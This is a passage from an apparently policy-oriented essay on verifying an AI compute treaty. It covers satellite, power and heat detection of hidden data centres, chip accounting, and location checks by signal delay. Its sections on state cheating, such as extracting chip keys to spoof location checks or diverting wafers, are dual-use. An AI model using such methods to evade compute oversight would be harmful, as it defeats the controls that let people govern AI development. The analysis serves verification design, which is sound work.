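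China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) says that Tencent's site can hold 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in tunnels. If we assume that each server draws 500 watts, those in the tunnels would need 25 megawatts, as much as about 19,000 H100s. So engineers can put a useful amount of computing equipment inside a hill. Tencent's site doesn't show that they can do it secretly, because state television filmed it and a news agency photographed it from outside in 2026.

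An underground data centre is not suspicious in itself, either. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* mentions operators who have looked at old bunkers, missile silos and a disused Norwegian mine because they are secure and have temperature benefits. An underground site still needs entrances, a power supply and a way to get rid of its heat, all of which a searcher can look for. Sensors on the ground may also pick up vibration from its fans and compressors, but they have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

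Underwater sites would be difficult to build without anyone noticing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines a cluster of 100,000 H100s in sealed pods on the seabed. The cluster would need a large power cable, which perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Those ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped doing so. Only a limited number of shipyards could make the pods. Once running, the pods would be hard to detect by sound, because listening devices would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, and wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies. According to the study, a cheat would be more likely to choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

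### Electricity supply

Training uses electricity steadily, whereas most shops and offices use much less when they are closed. A verifier with access to a utility's records could look for loads that hardly change. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is a reason to look more closely, but a load of 0.1 megawatts is normal for a mid-size commercial customer, and the United States has millions of such customers.

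It may help to compare the electricity a site uses with what its owner says it does. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have checked China's reported growth against its energy consumption in this way. A steelworks that used far more power than its output required would deserve a visit. But the excess would have to be large compared with normal variation, and an extra 0.2 megawatts at a steelworks would not be.

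A site with its own power supply may not appear in a utility's records at all. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, so one or a few could power a cluster of that size. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a forbidden training run, though not easily. Five thousand H100s would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use.

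These figures also fall as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that computing per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, so the power needed for the same computing after t years is

130 megawatts ÷ 1.6^t

After three years it is about 32 megawatts. After five it is

130 ÷ 1.6^5 ≈ 12 megawatts

In five years, computing capacity that now needs a large, conspicuous site could therefore fit into one only slightly larger than the size at which the image-classifying software began to fail.

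That only helps a cheat who can get the new chips. If a state hid 100,000 H100s before the treaty began and could not replace them, they would still draw 130 megawatts five years later. A treaty that froze chip progress would keep sites of a given capacity as visible as they were at the start. If it only slowed the improvement to 1.1-fold a year, a site with the same capacity as those H100s would need about 81 megawatts after five years, instead of 12 without the slowdown. Even under a freeze, hidden training would gradually become harder to detect, because better training methods would reduce the computing a cheat needed.

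### Waste heat

A disguised data centre gives off as much heat as an undisguised one, so Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising. However, the heat of a small site is hard to distinguish from other heat around it.

Thermal images from Landsat 8, an American satellite, have pixels 100 metres across. Spread evenly over one pixel, the 0.2 megawatts of heat from 160 H100s would come to 20 watts per square metre, about a fiftieth of midday sunshine. The 13 megawatts from 10,000 H100s would come to 1,300 watts per square metre, more than midday sunshine. Small sources are easier to see in sharper images, and at night or in winter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) mentions looking for roofs where snow doesn't build up.

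You cannot tell from heat alone whether a building is full of AI chips. In December 2025 the thermal-imaging company SatVu (2025) released a picture that it said revealed the activity inside one of America's largest data centres, a site in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. Foundries, bakeries and heated greenhouses also give off plenty of heat.

Water can make the heat much harder to detect. The seabed cluster in the underwater study would draw up to 200 megawatts, but along most open coasts the current would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. In calm water, the surface could warm by about 0.7 degrees or more, which a satellite might detect.

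### Purchases of cooling and electrical equipment

Even if a site is hidden, orders for its chillers, transformers and generators may show up in customs records and bank reports. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching these for unexplained purchases. In the early 2010s one bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. The US State Department also checks some buyers of military equipment before and after delivery.

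Such records are most likely to help find sites of tens of megawatts or more, which need a lot of heavy equipment at once. An order for enough cooling equipment for 160 H100s could be mistaken for a supermarket's. Customs records also leave out equipment a country makes for itself, and China has a large electrical industry.

A false explanation for a purchase can still be a clue, even when the goods are ordinary. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told inspectors that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour that inspectors later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

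### Staff, informants and intercepted messages

Large clusters need frequent maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour, and 160 would have one about every 13 days. Software can handle some interruptions, but others need a technician to replace a part or reconnect a cable. A large site will therefore probably have shifts of workers, whose cars or buses a satellite can see, while a small one may need only an occasional visit.

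An empty car park doesn't rule out a large data centre, either. SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the company's tunnel site needs no staff to run day to day. But Tencent uses the site to store data, and a long training run would probably need more repairs than storage does.

People who know about a site may also talk. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. They warn that the success of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Suppose that each of n people has the same chance q of revealing the project in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

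1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent for a project of 20 people and more than 99 per cent for one of 500. The formula is a simplification, since a few people usually know much more than the rest, but it shows why informants are more likely to expose a large site than a small one.

Paying and protecting whistleblowers could raise q. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who revealed that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A government could do more than a bank to stop its staff from contacting outsiders, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors hold regular interviews in person. Inspectors could interview only the people they knew about. Following the careers of AI researchers might reveal others, but Scher and Thiergart note that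 this would raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

Intercepted communications may expose a project, for instance when an official discusses it on an insecure line. The training itself is harder to detect this way. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the heaviest traffic runs between chips inside the building. Traffic to the outside is lighter and occasional, such as a download of training data, and a site without an internet connection produces none. Cluster size matters less for interception than for satellite detection, because a careless message about 160 chips could reveal as much as one about 100,000.

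### Undeclared chips in declared buildings

A cheat could also put extra chips in a data centre already declared under the treaty. Inspectors would see nothing unusual in satellite images or power lines, because the building is known to be a data centre. The servers for 160 H100s would add about 0.2 per cent to the electricity use of a 100-megawatt site, far less than the usual error in an estimate made from outside. To detect the extra servers, even an inspector with an accurate electricity meter would have to know the site's legitimate consumption to within 0.2 per cent.

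Lawfare reports that more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres use colocation, in which several companies rent space for their servers in the same building. The tenants often swap equipment, so an inspector's count could soon be out of date, and the building's owner may not know what every rack contains.

Inspectors would have to go inside a building to find such chips. Nuclear inspectors already compare a plant with its declared floor plan, measure rooms, and sometimes use equipment that can detect alterations or nearby underground rooms. Inspectors at a data centre would also have to open the racks. Some governments would probably object, since a rule covering every medium-sized data centre would bring inspectors into buildings that run classified networks. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason for tracking AI chips instead of trying to inspect all data centres.

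### Screening ten thousand sites

Suppose that a verifier has a list of 10,000 industrial sites, one of which contains a hidden data centre. An infrared search has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the hidden data centre and a 2 per cent chance of flagging each innocent site by mistake:

9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

The chance that any given flagged site is the real one is therefore

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.4 per cent

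An inspector who visited a random site from the flagged list would almost certainly be wasting a trip. Now suppose that a second check, perhaps of electricity records, has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the hidden data centre and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It clears all but about two of the 200 innocent sites. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the chance that a site flagged by both is real becomes

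(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 2) ≈ 29 per cent

About three sites would be left, few enough to inspect at short notice. Baker recommends this general approach for nuclear sites, using cheap, error-prone methods to find suspicious sites and expensive, reliable ones to check them. Shortening the list also raises the risk of missing the real site, which now has only an 81 per cent chance of staying on it.

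The result depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. A cold store has large chillers and also uses electricity steadily, so a site that the infrared search wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the electricity check. If the second check wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the 200 false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 40 innocent sites would remain, and the chance that a flagged site was real would be only 2 per cent. A tip from an informant would be more useful than another measurement of heat or power, because it would be wrong for different reasons.

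All these figures are made up, and the example assumes that a hidden site exists. If there were none, the two independent checks would still flag about two innocent sites. The 90 per cent detection rate is also generous for a small cluster. An infrared search for 160 H100s might do little better than picking sites at random.

### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Nuclear treaties offer the longest record of looking for hidden facilities. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the sites that member states declare. Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected site. The inspectors were much less successful at finding undeclared sites.

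Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons before 1991, using secret facilities that inspectors had missed. The inspectors investigated these facilities only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much greater powers than usual.

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. An Iranian opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing it, though Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. Fordow, a second enrichment plant, is inside a mountain. Iran told the IAEA about it in 2009, shortly before Western governments announced it, and reportedly only after learning that their intelligence agencies had found it.

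Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about a suspected reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. The IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Except in Iraq, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. None of the four began through the IAEA's own routine work. Inspectors still mattered, because other states might not have believed an accusation that came only from a rival's spies.

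After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated additional agreements that let inspectors visit almost any location in a participating country, usually with 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while such an agreement was in force, although inspectors did find traces of undeclared nuclear work in Iran. That could mean the agreements deter cheating, or that few states have tried. The IAEA also needs time to become confident that a state is hiding nothing. In 2021 it was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with these agreements had undeclared material or activities.

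AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways, most of which make AI harder to verify. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and tiny particles can remain after a state has moved the material. Inspectors found such particles at three suspected sites in Iran. Chips leave no such residue. A state also has few innocent reasons to keep a nuclear plant secret, whereas a failure to register AI chips may be an oversight.

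Verifiers also have less time to find a secret training run, which may last six months, than a bomb programme, which takes years. Destroying a reactor stops it from producing plutonium, but the owners of a finished model can copy it to other places, so a verifier who finds the training site a year later may find only the machines.

The nuclear record also leaves out any secret projects that nobody has discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, partly because states that acquire nuclear weapons usually want others to know, for deterrence or prestige. A government with a secretly trained model might prefer to use it quietly, so a lack of known violations would be weaker evidence of compliance with an AI treaty than with a nuclear one.

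### How far the experts disagree

Epoch AI argues that large data centres are discoverable because "it's hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep their equipment from overheating. Scher and Thiergart write that hidden data centres may be difficult to detect. The two claims mostly concern sites of different sizes. Epoch AI is describing data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts, and it can easily miss those below 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart's main example is a cluster of 5,000 chips drawing 6 megawatts, and they call 100,000 H100s in one place a "likely detectable quantity".

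The difference comes partly from the size of the sites and partly from the kind of operator each has in mind. Epoch AI's evidence comes from companies that leave their chillers in plain view. Scher and Thiergart assume a capable government that is trying to deceive the people looking for it, and they expect it could fairly easily disguise a cluster's extra cooling. Epoch AI and Scher and Thiergart could therefore make different predictions about the same site of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 H100s, and no public test has shown which would be right.

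Neither view gives much reason to expect satellites to find the few hundred chips that could break the MIRI draft's limit. A verifier would depend largely on informants, luck and inspections. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for new data centres, but they expect to learn more by following AI chips from the factories that make them.

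## Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

A government can put a data centre in a tunnel or a disused factory, but it still needs chips, which very few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

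Several proposals therefore follow the chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings. A chip missing from the count is the same clue whether it is in a tunnel or a supermarket's back room, so the method doesn't get weaker as sites get smaller in the way that satellite images do. It does need a very accurate count. The sum itself is simple:

Missing chips = chips at the start + chips made since − chips certified as destroyed − chips located

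Suppose that a treaty begins with 10 million chips in the world. In the first year factories make another million, owners scrap 200,000 under supervision, and inspectors locate 10.65 million:

10,000,000 + 1,000,000 − 200,000 − 10,650,000 = 150,000 missing

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium. A shortfall in chips may mean that someone has hidden them, but it may also come from a clerical error or a wrong starting figure. Most of the difficulty is in the starting figure, because inspectors have to reconstruct it from old records, whereas they can watch production and scrapping once the treaty is in force.

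### Watching the factories

Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor every stage of AI chip production, from making the memory and processors to testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If a monitored factory closed or switched to other products, inspectors would supervise the change before leaving.

Inspectors could film the production line and count parts at each stage. They would need to count the rejects too, because every chip factory makes some faulty chips and a manager could record good ones as faulty. At a plant that makes a million H100s a year, falsely rejecting 0.1 per cent of them would leave 1,000 working chips uncounted, enough for six simultaneous six-month training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

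Inspectors could also check the memory makers' records. Each H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so those 1,000 chips would need 5,000 stacks. If the memory makers had shipped 5,000 more stacks than the declared chips could account for, inspectors would know to look at the rejects again. A cheat would therefore have to falsify records at two companies, possibly in two countries.

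TSMC is based in Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state and which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed factory inspections among the methods that need a state's permission, along with inspections of data centres and AI developers. Factory inspections are probably the most practical part of chip accounting, because there are few factories to visit and inspectors can be there before the chips leave.

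### From the factory to a declared site

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would also have to submit a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give the type, number and location of the chips, how they were connected, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days.

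Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Without that rule, an owner could show the same servers to inspectors in two cities.

Countries would also have to gather their chips into a manageable number of places. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners, if they could be made secure enough. Clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared, monitored sites. Their owners could keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with international flights to any declared cluster within 12 hours.

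Listing weapons is a common first step in arms treaties. The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exchanged lists of their largest warships, with the tonnage of each. A navy had a few dozen such ships, whereas a register of AI chips would have millions of entries.

Inspectors could not test every chip, so they would have to take samples. The formula used earlier for informants applies here as well. If a share f of the chips on the register are absent or fake, and inspectors test n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one bad entry is

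1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry in a chip register, inspectors would need to test about 200 chips if 1.5 per cent of the entries were false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent were. If only 160 entries out of 10 million were false, they would need to test about 187,000. Each test could require the chip to do a calculation at its rated speed. A dummy server like those in the Super Micro case would fail this test.

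Sampling can reveal false entries in the register but not chips that were never entered. To detect missing chips, inspectors have to compare the register with outside records of how many chips exist.

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until inspectors had supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. Owners could not sell parts from it without permission. A technician can sometimes make one working server out of two broken ones, and without these rules the easiest way to explain a missing chip would be to say it broke.

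### The chips already sold

None of these rules applied when today's chips left the factory. To find those chips, Scher and colleagues propose that investigators start with the sales records of server makers and of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and compare them with what owners have declared. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

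But the trail often stops at a reseller. American rules already require exporters to find out who will use a chip. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reports that enforcement still has gaps and calls for stronger checks on middlemen. Its examples of Chinese buyers include a university that awarded a contract for a facial-recognition server. A purchase that small would be easy to miss among millions of sales.

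A sales record can also mislead even when it names the buyer correctly. By the end of May 2026, the US government had told companies to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese firms' businesses outside China. *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the guidance suggested subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia may have been receiving these chips. A sales record would show a delivery to Malaysia, and an investigator would need company records to learn who controlled the chips.

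Older chips are even harder to count. Scher and colleagues propose collecting sales records for "the previous few years", which might not go back to 2017, when Nvidia began selling the V100. Since then a V100 may have passed through a cloud company, a second-hand dealer and a university, and some of those owners may no longer exist. In its count of chips in China, ChinaTalk is least confident about the A100, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide, and more confident about later models that Nvidia designed only for China.

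Owners can also plausibly explain why old chips are missing. Suppose Chinese owners could not produce 5 per cent of the 198,000 A100s in ChinaTalk's estimate and said they had thrown them away years ago. That would be 9,900 chips, and the explanation might well be true for nearly all of them. But a six-month training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 515 A100s, or about 0.26 per cent of the 198,000. The treaty's destruction certificates would not help, because nobody was issuing them when the chips broke.

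Public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips are far too imprecise to settle such questions. Epoch AI compiles its figures from companies' comments on their earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. The mistake had added around a million H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent, to its world total, according to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026). That error is larger than the share of chips that some treaty plans expect to lose.

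A treaty body should do better than this, since it could demand the companies' own records and serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) would give it a starting point, as it already breaks down chip ownership among the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. Investigators would probably spend most of their time on the thousands of smaller owners, because the big American owners are few and have accounts that auditors can check.

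To find these smaller owners, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments require owners to report clusters, pay people to hand over their chips, offer cheap electricity at declared sites and buy broken hardware so that nobody repairs it. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers on the black market and watch repair shops, where a supposedly dead chip might turn up.

These methods depend on a government that wants to find the chips. If the government itself is hiding them, its police won't look hard and its sales records may be forged. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering chips at declared sites may not be enough in that case. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records, interview some of the people involved and ask for challenge inspections. They would also need help from spies, as they would when searching for undeclared buildings.

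The draft's 120 days are very short for all this work. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version, in which countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would help inspectors, who could begin with sites they already know about, but they warn that it would also give a cheat more time to hide smaller clusters. A cheat could start well before either deadline anyway, because treaty negotiations take months and would give everyone warning.

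### Where the figure of 98.5 per cent comes from

The best-known estimate of how well counting chips could work comes from Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research non-profit. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause new training, locate each other's chips and then develop AI slowly under joint supervision. Five of its authors put the chance that governments will do this at between 3 and 15 per cent.

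In the story described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, as do the factories and other suppliers. Within a year, investigators have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of these chips. For the remaining 0.5 per cent, both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

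In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander says that the AI Futures Project estimates it can track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander wrote parts of Plan A but isn't one of its listed authors, and he refers readers to its supplement on covert projects for the method. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side could send auditors.

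The supplement's own estimate, as a reader quotes it in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, covers a narrower case, in which China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, while the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. The estimate is that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be in that range.

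The 0.1 per cent figure is the optimistic end of an uncertain forecast. If the remaining probability is split evenly, there is a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worse than the pessimistic end. The estimate also allows for cases where the United States has strong suspicions but no proof. It would presumably be higher if China had prepared for three years instead of one.

The percentages are shares of the world's computing power, so they look smaller than they would as shares of China's, the comparison that matters to Washington. At the end of 2025 China had roughly a tenth of the world total. If it still had a tenth when the deal began, 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power would equal about 14 per cent of China's. Astral Codex Ten writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit, but the supplement's range doesn't support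 a claim that strong.

All these figures come from the authors' judgement and modelling. Nobody has tried to find every AI chip in even a small country and compared the result with the true number. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". The estimate of 1 per cent untraceable sales comes from a story, although the authors presumably found it plausible.

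The world's stock of chips is also much larger in the story than it is now. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of it, the stock is 280 million. The optimistic 0.1 per cent would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the pessimistic 1.4 per cent would be 3.9 million. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance of later detection. If each is equivalent to one H100 and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

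Plan A can accept this because it aims to stop a secret project from reaching superintelligence before the supervised one is safe, not to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That conclusion depends on how fast the project could improve its training methods, which is harder to estimate than the number of chips it had.

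### What the missing chips could do

For a treaty with a fixed limit on training compute, a percentage means little until someone converts it into FLOP. Suppose that the world has 10 million H100s, somewhat fewer than the H100-equivalents that actually exist. If inspectors cannot find 1.5 per cent of them, 150,000 are missing. If all of these ended up with one cheat and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, they could together perform

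150,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. If only 0.1 per cent of the chips were missing, the cheat would have 10,000 and need about 290 days.

| Training compute | Time with 150,000 H100s (1.5% missing) | Time with 10,000 H100s (0.1% missing) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 days | 29 days |
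| 10^26 FLOP | 20 days | 290 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 195 days | 8 years |

The same calculation shows how accurate the count must be. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 180 days needs about 160,000 H100s, or 1.6 per cent of 10 million, so a count that located 98.5 per cent of all chips would be just accurate enough to enforce a limit of 10^27. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the count could miss no more than 0.16 per cent. For 10^24, it could miss no more than 0.0016 per cent, or one chip in 62,500, and no inventory of old computer equipment is likely to be that accurate.

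The required accuracy also rises as the world makes more chips. A hidden cluster of 160 H100s is 0.0016 per cent of 10 million, but less than 0.0001 per cent of the 280 million in Plan A's story. If a treaty allowed factories to keep producing, inspectors would have to become more accurate each year to keep the number of missing chips constant.

These times are worst cases, because many of the missing chips would be broken, wrongly recorded or in the hands of people with no interest in training a large model. Unless it had set chips aside before the treaty, a cheat that wanted 150,000 of them would have to collect them from hundreds or thousands of owners, any of whom might reveal the plan. A government that needed only 160 would have little trouble collecting them.

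A small shortfall is also weak evidence of cheating. If honest mistakes normally left 0.1 per cent of chips unaccounted for, inspectors who found 10,000 missing would have no particular reason to accuse anyone. They could instead check where the chips went missing. Losses spread across a hundred thousand owners would probably be due to bad bookkeeping, but 10,000 chips missing from three shipments to the same company would justify a challenge inspection.

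### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

An accurate count would still go out of date if owners moved their chips after an inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can visit, and could start at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, security features built into the chips can transmit their location.

The usual proposal for remote checks relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the answer, and the server measures the time taken. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than

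Maximum distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, so it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Cables take detours and computers need time to reply, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance.

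The method suits export controls, where the question is often which country a chip is in, but it is much less useful for finding hidden sites inside a large country. Moving a chip from a declared data centre near Beijing to a warehouse 50 kilometres away would add at most about half a millisecond to the signal's round trip by a direct cable, and ordinary network delays could hide the difference.

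It also works only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone copies the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer at the declared site can answer in its place while the real chip trains a model elsewhere. Extracting a key from a well-protected chip is difficult, but a government laboratory could spend months on it and practise on as many chips as it liked. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current AI chips would withstand this.

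A chip that is disconnected from the internet cannot respond to a remote check. Inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone, and the owner may say that it has broken. The inspectors would then have a reason to visit. Remote checks would still save work, since inspectors could concentrate on the chips that had stopped responding instead of choosing at random.

So far, interest in these checks has come mainly from people trying to enforce American export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software based partly on signal delay. The software would be optional for customers and available first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have better security features than older models. Avellar's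 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of checks that the American government could introduce within about a year.

Voluntary software is a weak way to verify a treaty because people with something to hide would not install it. Scher and colleagues suggest combining location tracking with essential security updates so that owners have a reason to accept both. They expect this to work mainly against private owners. A state could keep its chips offline and manage without the updates.

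Better hardware would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could resist a capable state cheating in secret. They hope engineers could add such features to existing chips within one or two years, but only "if chips are already being tracked". Inspectors can't retrofit chips they haven't found, so retrofitting would only help them keep track of chips they already know about.

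Some monitoring equipment can go around the chip instead of inside it. Inspectors could seal server cabinets and install cameras at the doors. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres, using devices that tap the network so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both the seals and the taps would work only at sites that inspectors already knew about. This equipment would mainly help check what declared chips were doing, though seals would also make it harder to remove a chip unnoticed.

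### Secret factories

A cheat might try to avoid the count by making its own chips. A modern chip factory needs hundreds of specialised machines, an extremely clean building, unusual chemicals and experienced engineers. Much of the machinery needs regular servicing by its makers, who are mostly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Under the MIRI draft, no country could sell or transfer chipmaking machines without approval, and inspectors would track the machines as well as the chips. Scher and colleagues think this supply chain would be hard to copy in secret.

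That is convincing for the newest chips, which need ASML's EUV machines, but less so for older designs. TSMC made both the V100 and the A100 with deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that many more factories own, including some in China. If a treaty tracked only EUV machines, someone might still be able to secretly make chips as good as the A100, and 515 of those could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The draft's wording avoids this gap by defining advanced chips as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the A100 and the V100. But that definition would also mean monitoring a great many factories that mostly make chips for phones, cars and other ordinary products.

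For a small run, a country with a declared factory wouldn't need a secret one. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 430 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs. Chipmakers print many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. If each wafer gives 20 working 910Bs, which is an assumption, the cheat needs

430 ÷ 20 ≈ 22 wafers

A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, and someone who diverted 22 good ones by recording them as spoiled would have enough processors for the run. They would also need memory and somewhere to package the chips, and inspectors might be watching those too. But taking a few wafers from a working factory looks far easier than secretly building a new one, so factory inspectors would have to track spoiled wafers as carefully as finished chips.

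A secret factory makes more sense for a government that wants a steady supply of chips for many years. On the same assumption, a small line that processed 100 wafers a month would produce 2,000 910Bs a month, or 24,000 in a year. The first month's output would be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. But the small line would need nearly the same variety of machines as a large one, and it would need spare parts for as long as it ran. Intelligence agencies would therefore have many more chances to notice it than to notice a stock of chips hidden before the treaty began.

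### Chips in countries outside the treaty

Members could refuse to sell new chips to a country that hadn't signed, but the chips already there would remain. Members could estimate how many there were from sales records. Without permission to inspect, they could not check whether the chips still worked, who was using them or whether the owners had sold them on. If such countries together had 1 per cent of the assumed 10 million H100s, they would have 100,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

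Members would also have to stop these chips from coming back. A government that had signed could secretly buy 160 old H100s from a country that hadn't, and the treaty's count would miss them because they had never been on the register. Customs officers would be looking for about 20 ordinary-looking servers. Members would need to keep a separate estimate of the chips outside the treaty and treat any large fall in it as a possible import by a member.

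Plan A tries to reduce the problem by offering other countries access to the supervised AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth if they join. The MIRI draft relies more on pressure, beginning with export controls and sanctions. Either approach might work with a country that owns a few thousand imported chips.

Both plans would need China to take part, because it can design and make AI chips without Nvidia or TSMC. If China stayed out, the members could count only the chips they had sold it, plus whatever they could learn about smuggling. Their estimate of the chips in China would become less accurate every year as Huawei produced more.

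## Dealing with training spread over many small sites

A government could spread the chips missing from the count over many small sites and try to train a single model on all of them. Until recently this was impractical, because chips working on the same model had to exchange data constantly. Research since 2023 has loosened that requirement, but the new methods waste some computing, which gives the people looking for the chips more to find.

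### Why chips usually share a site
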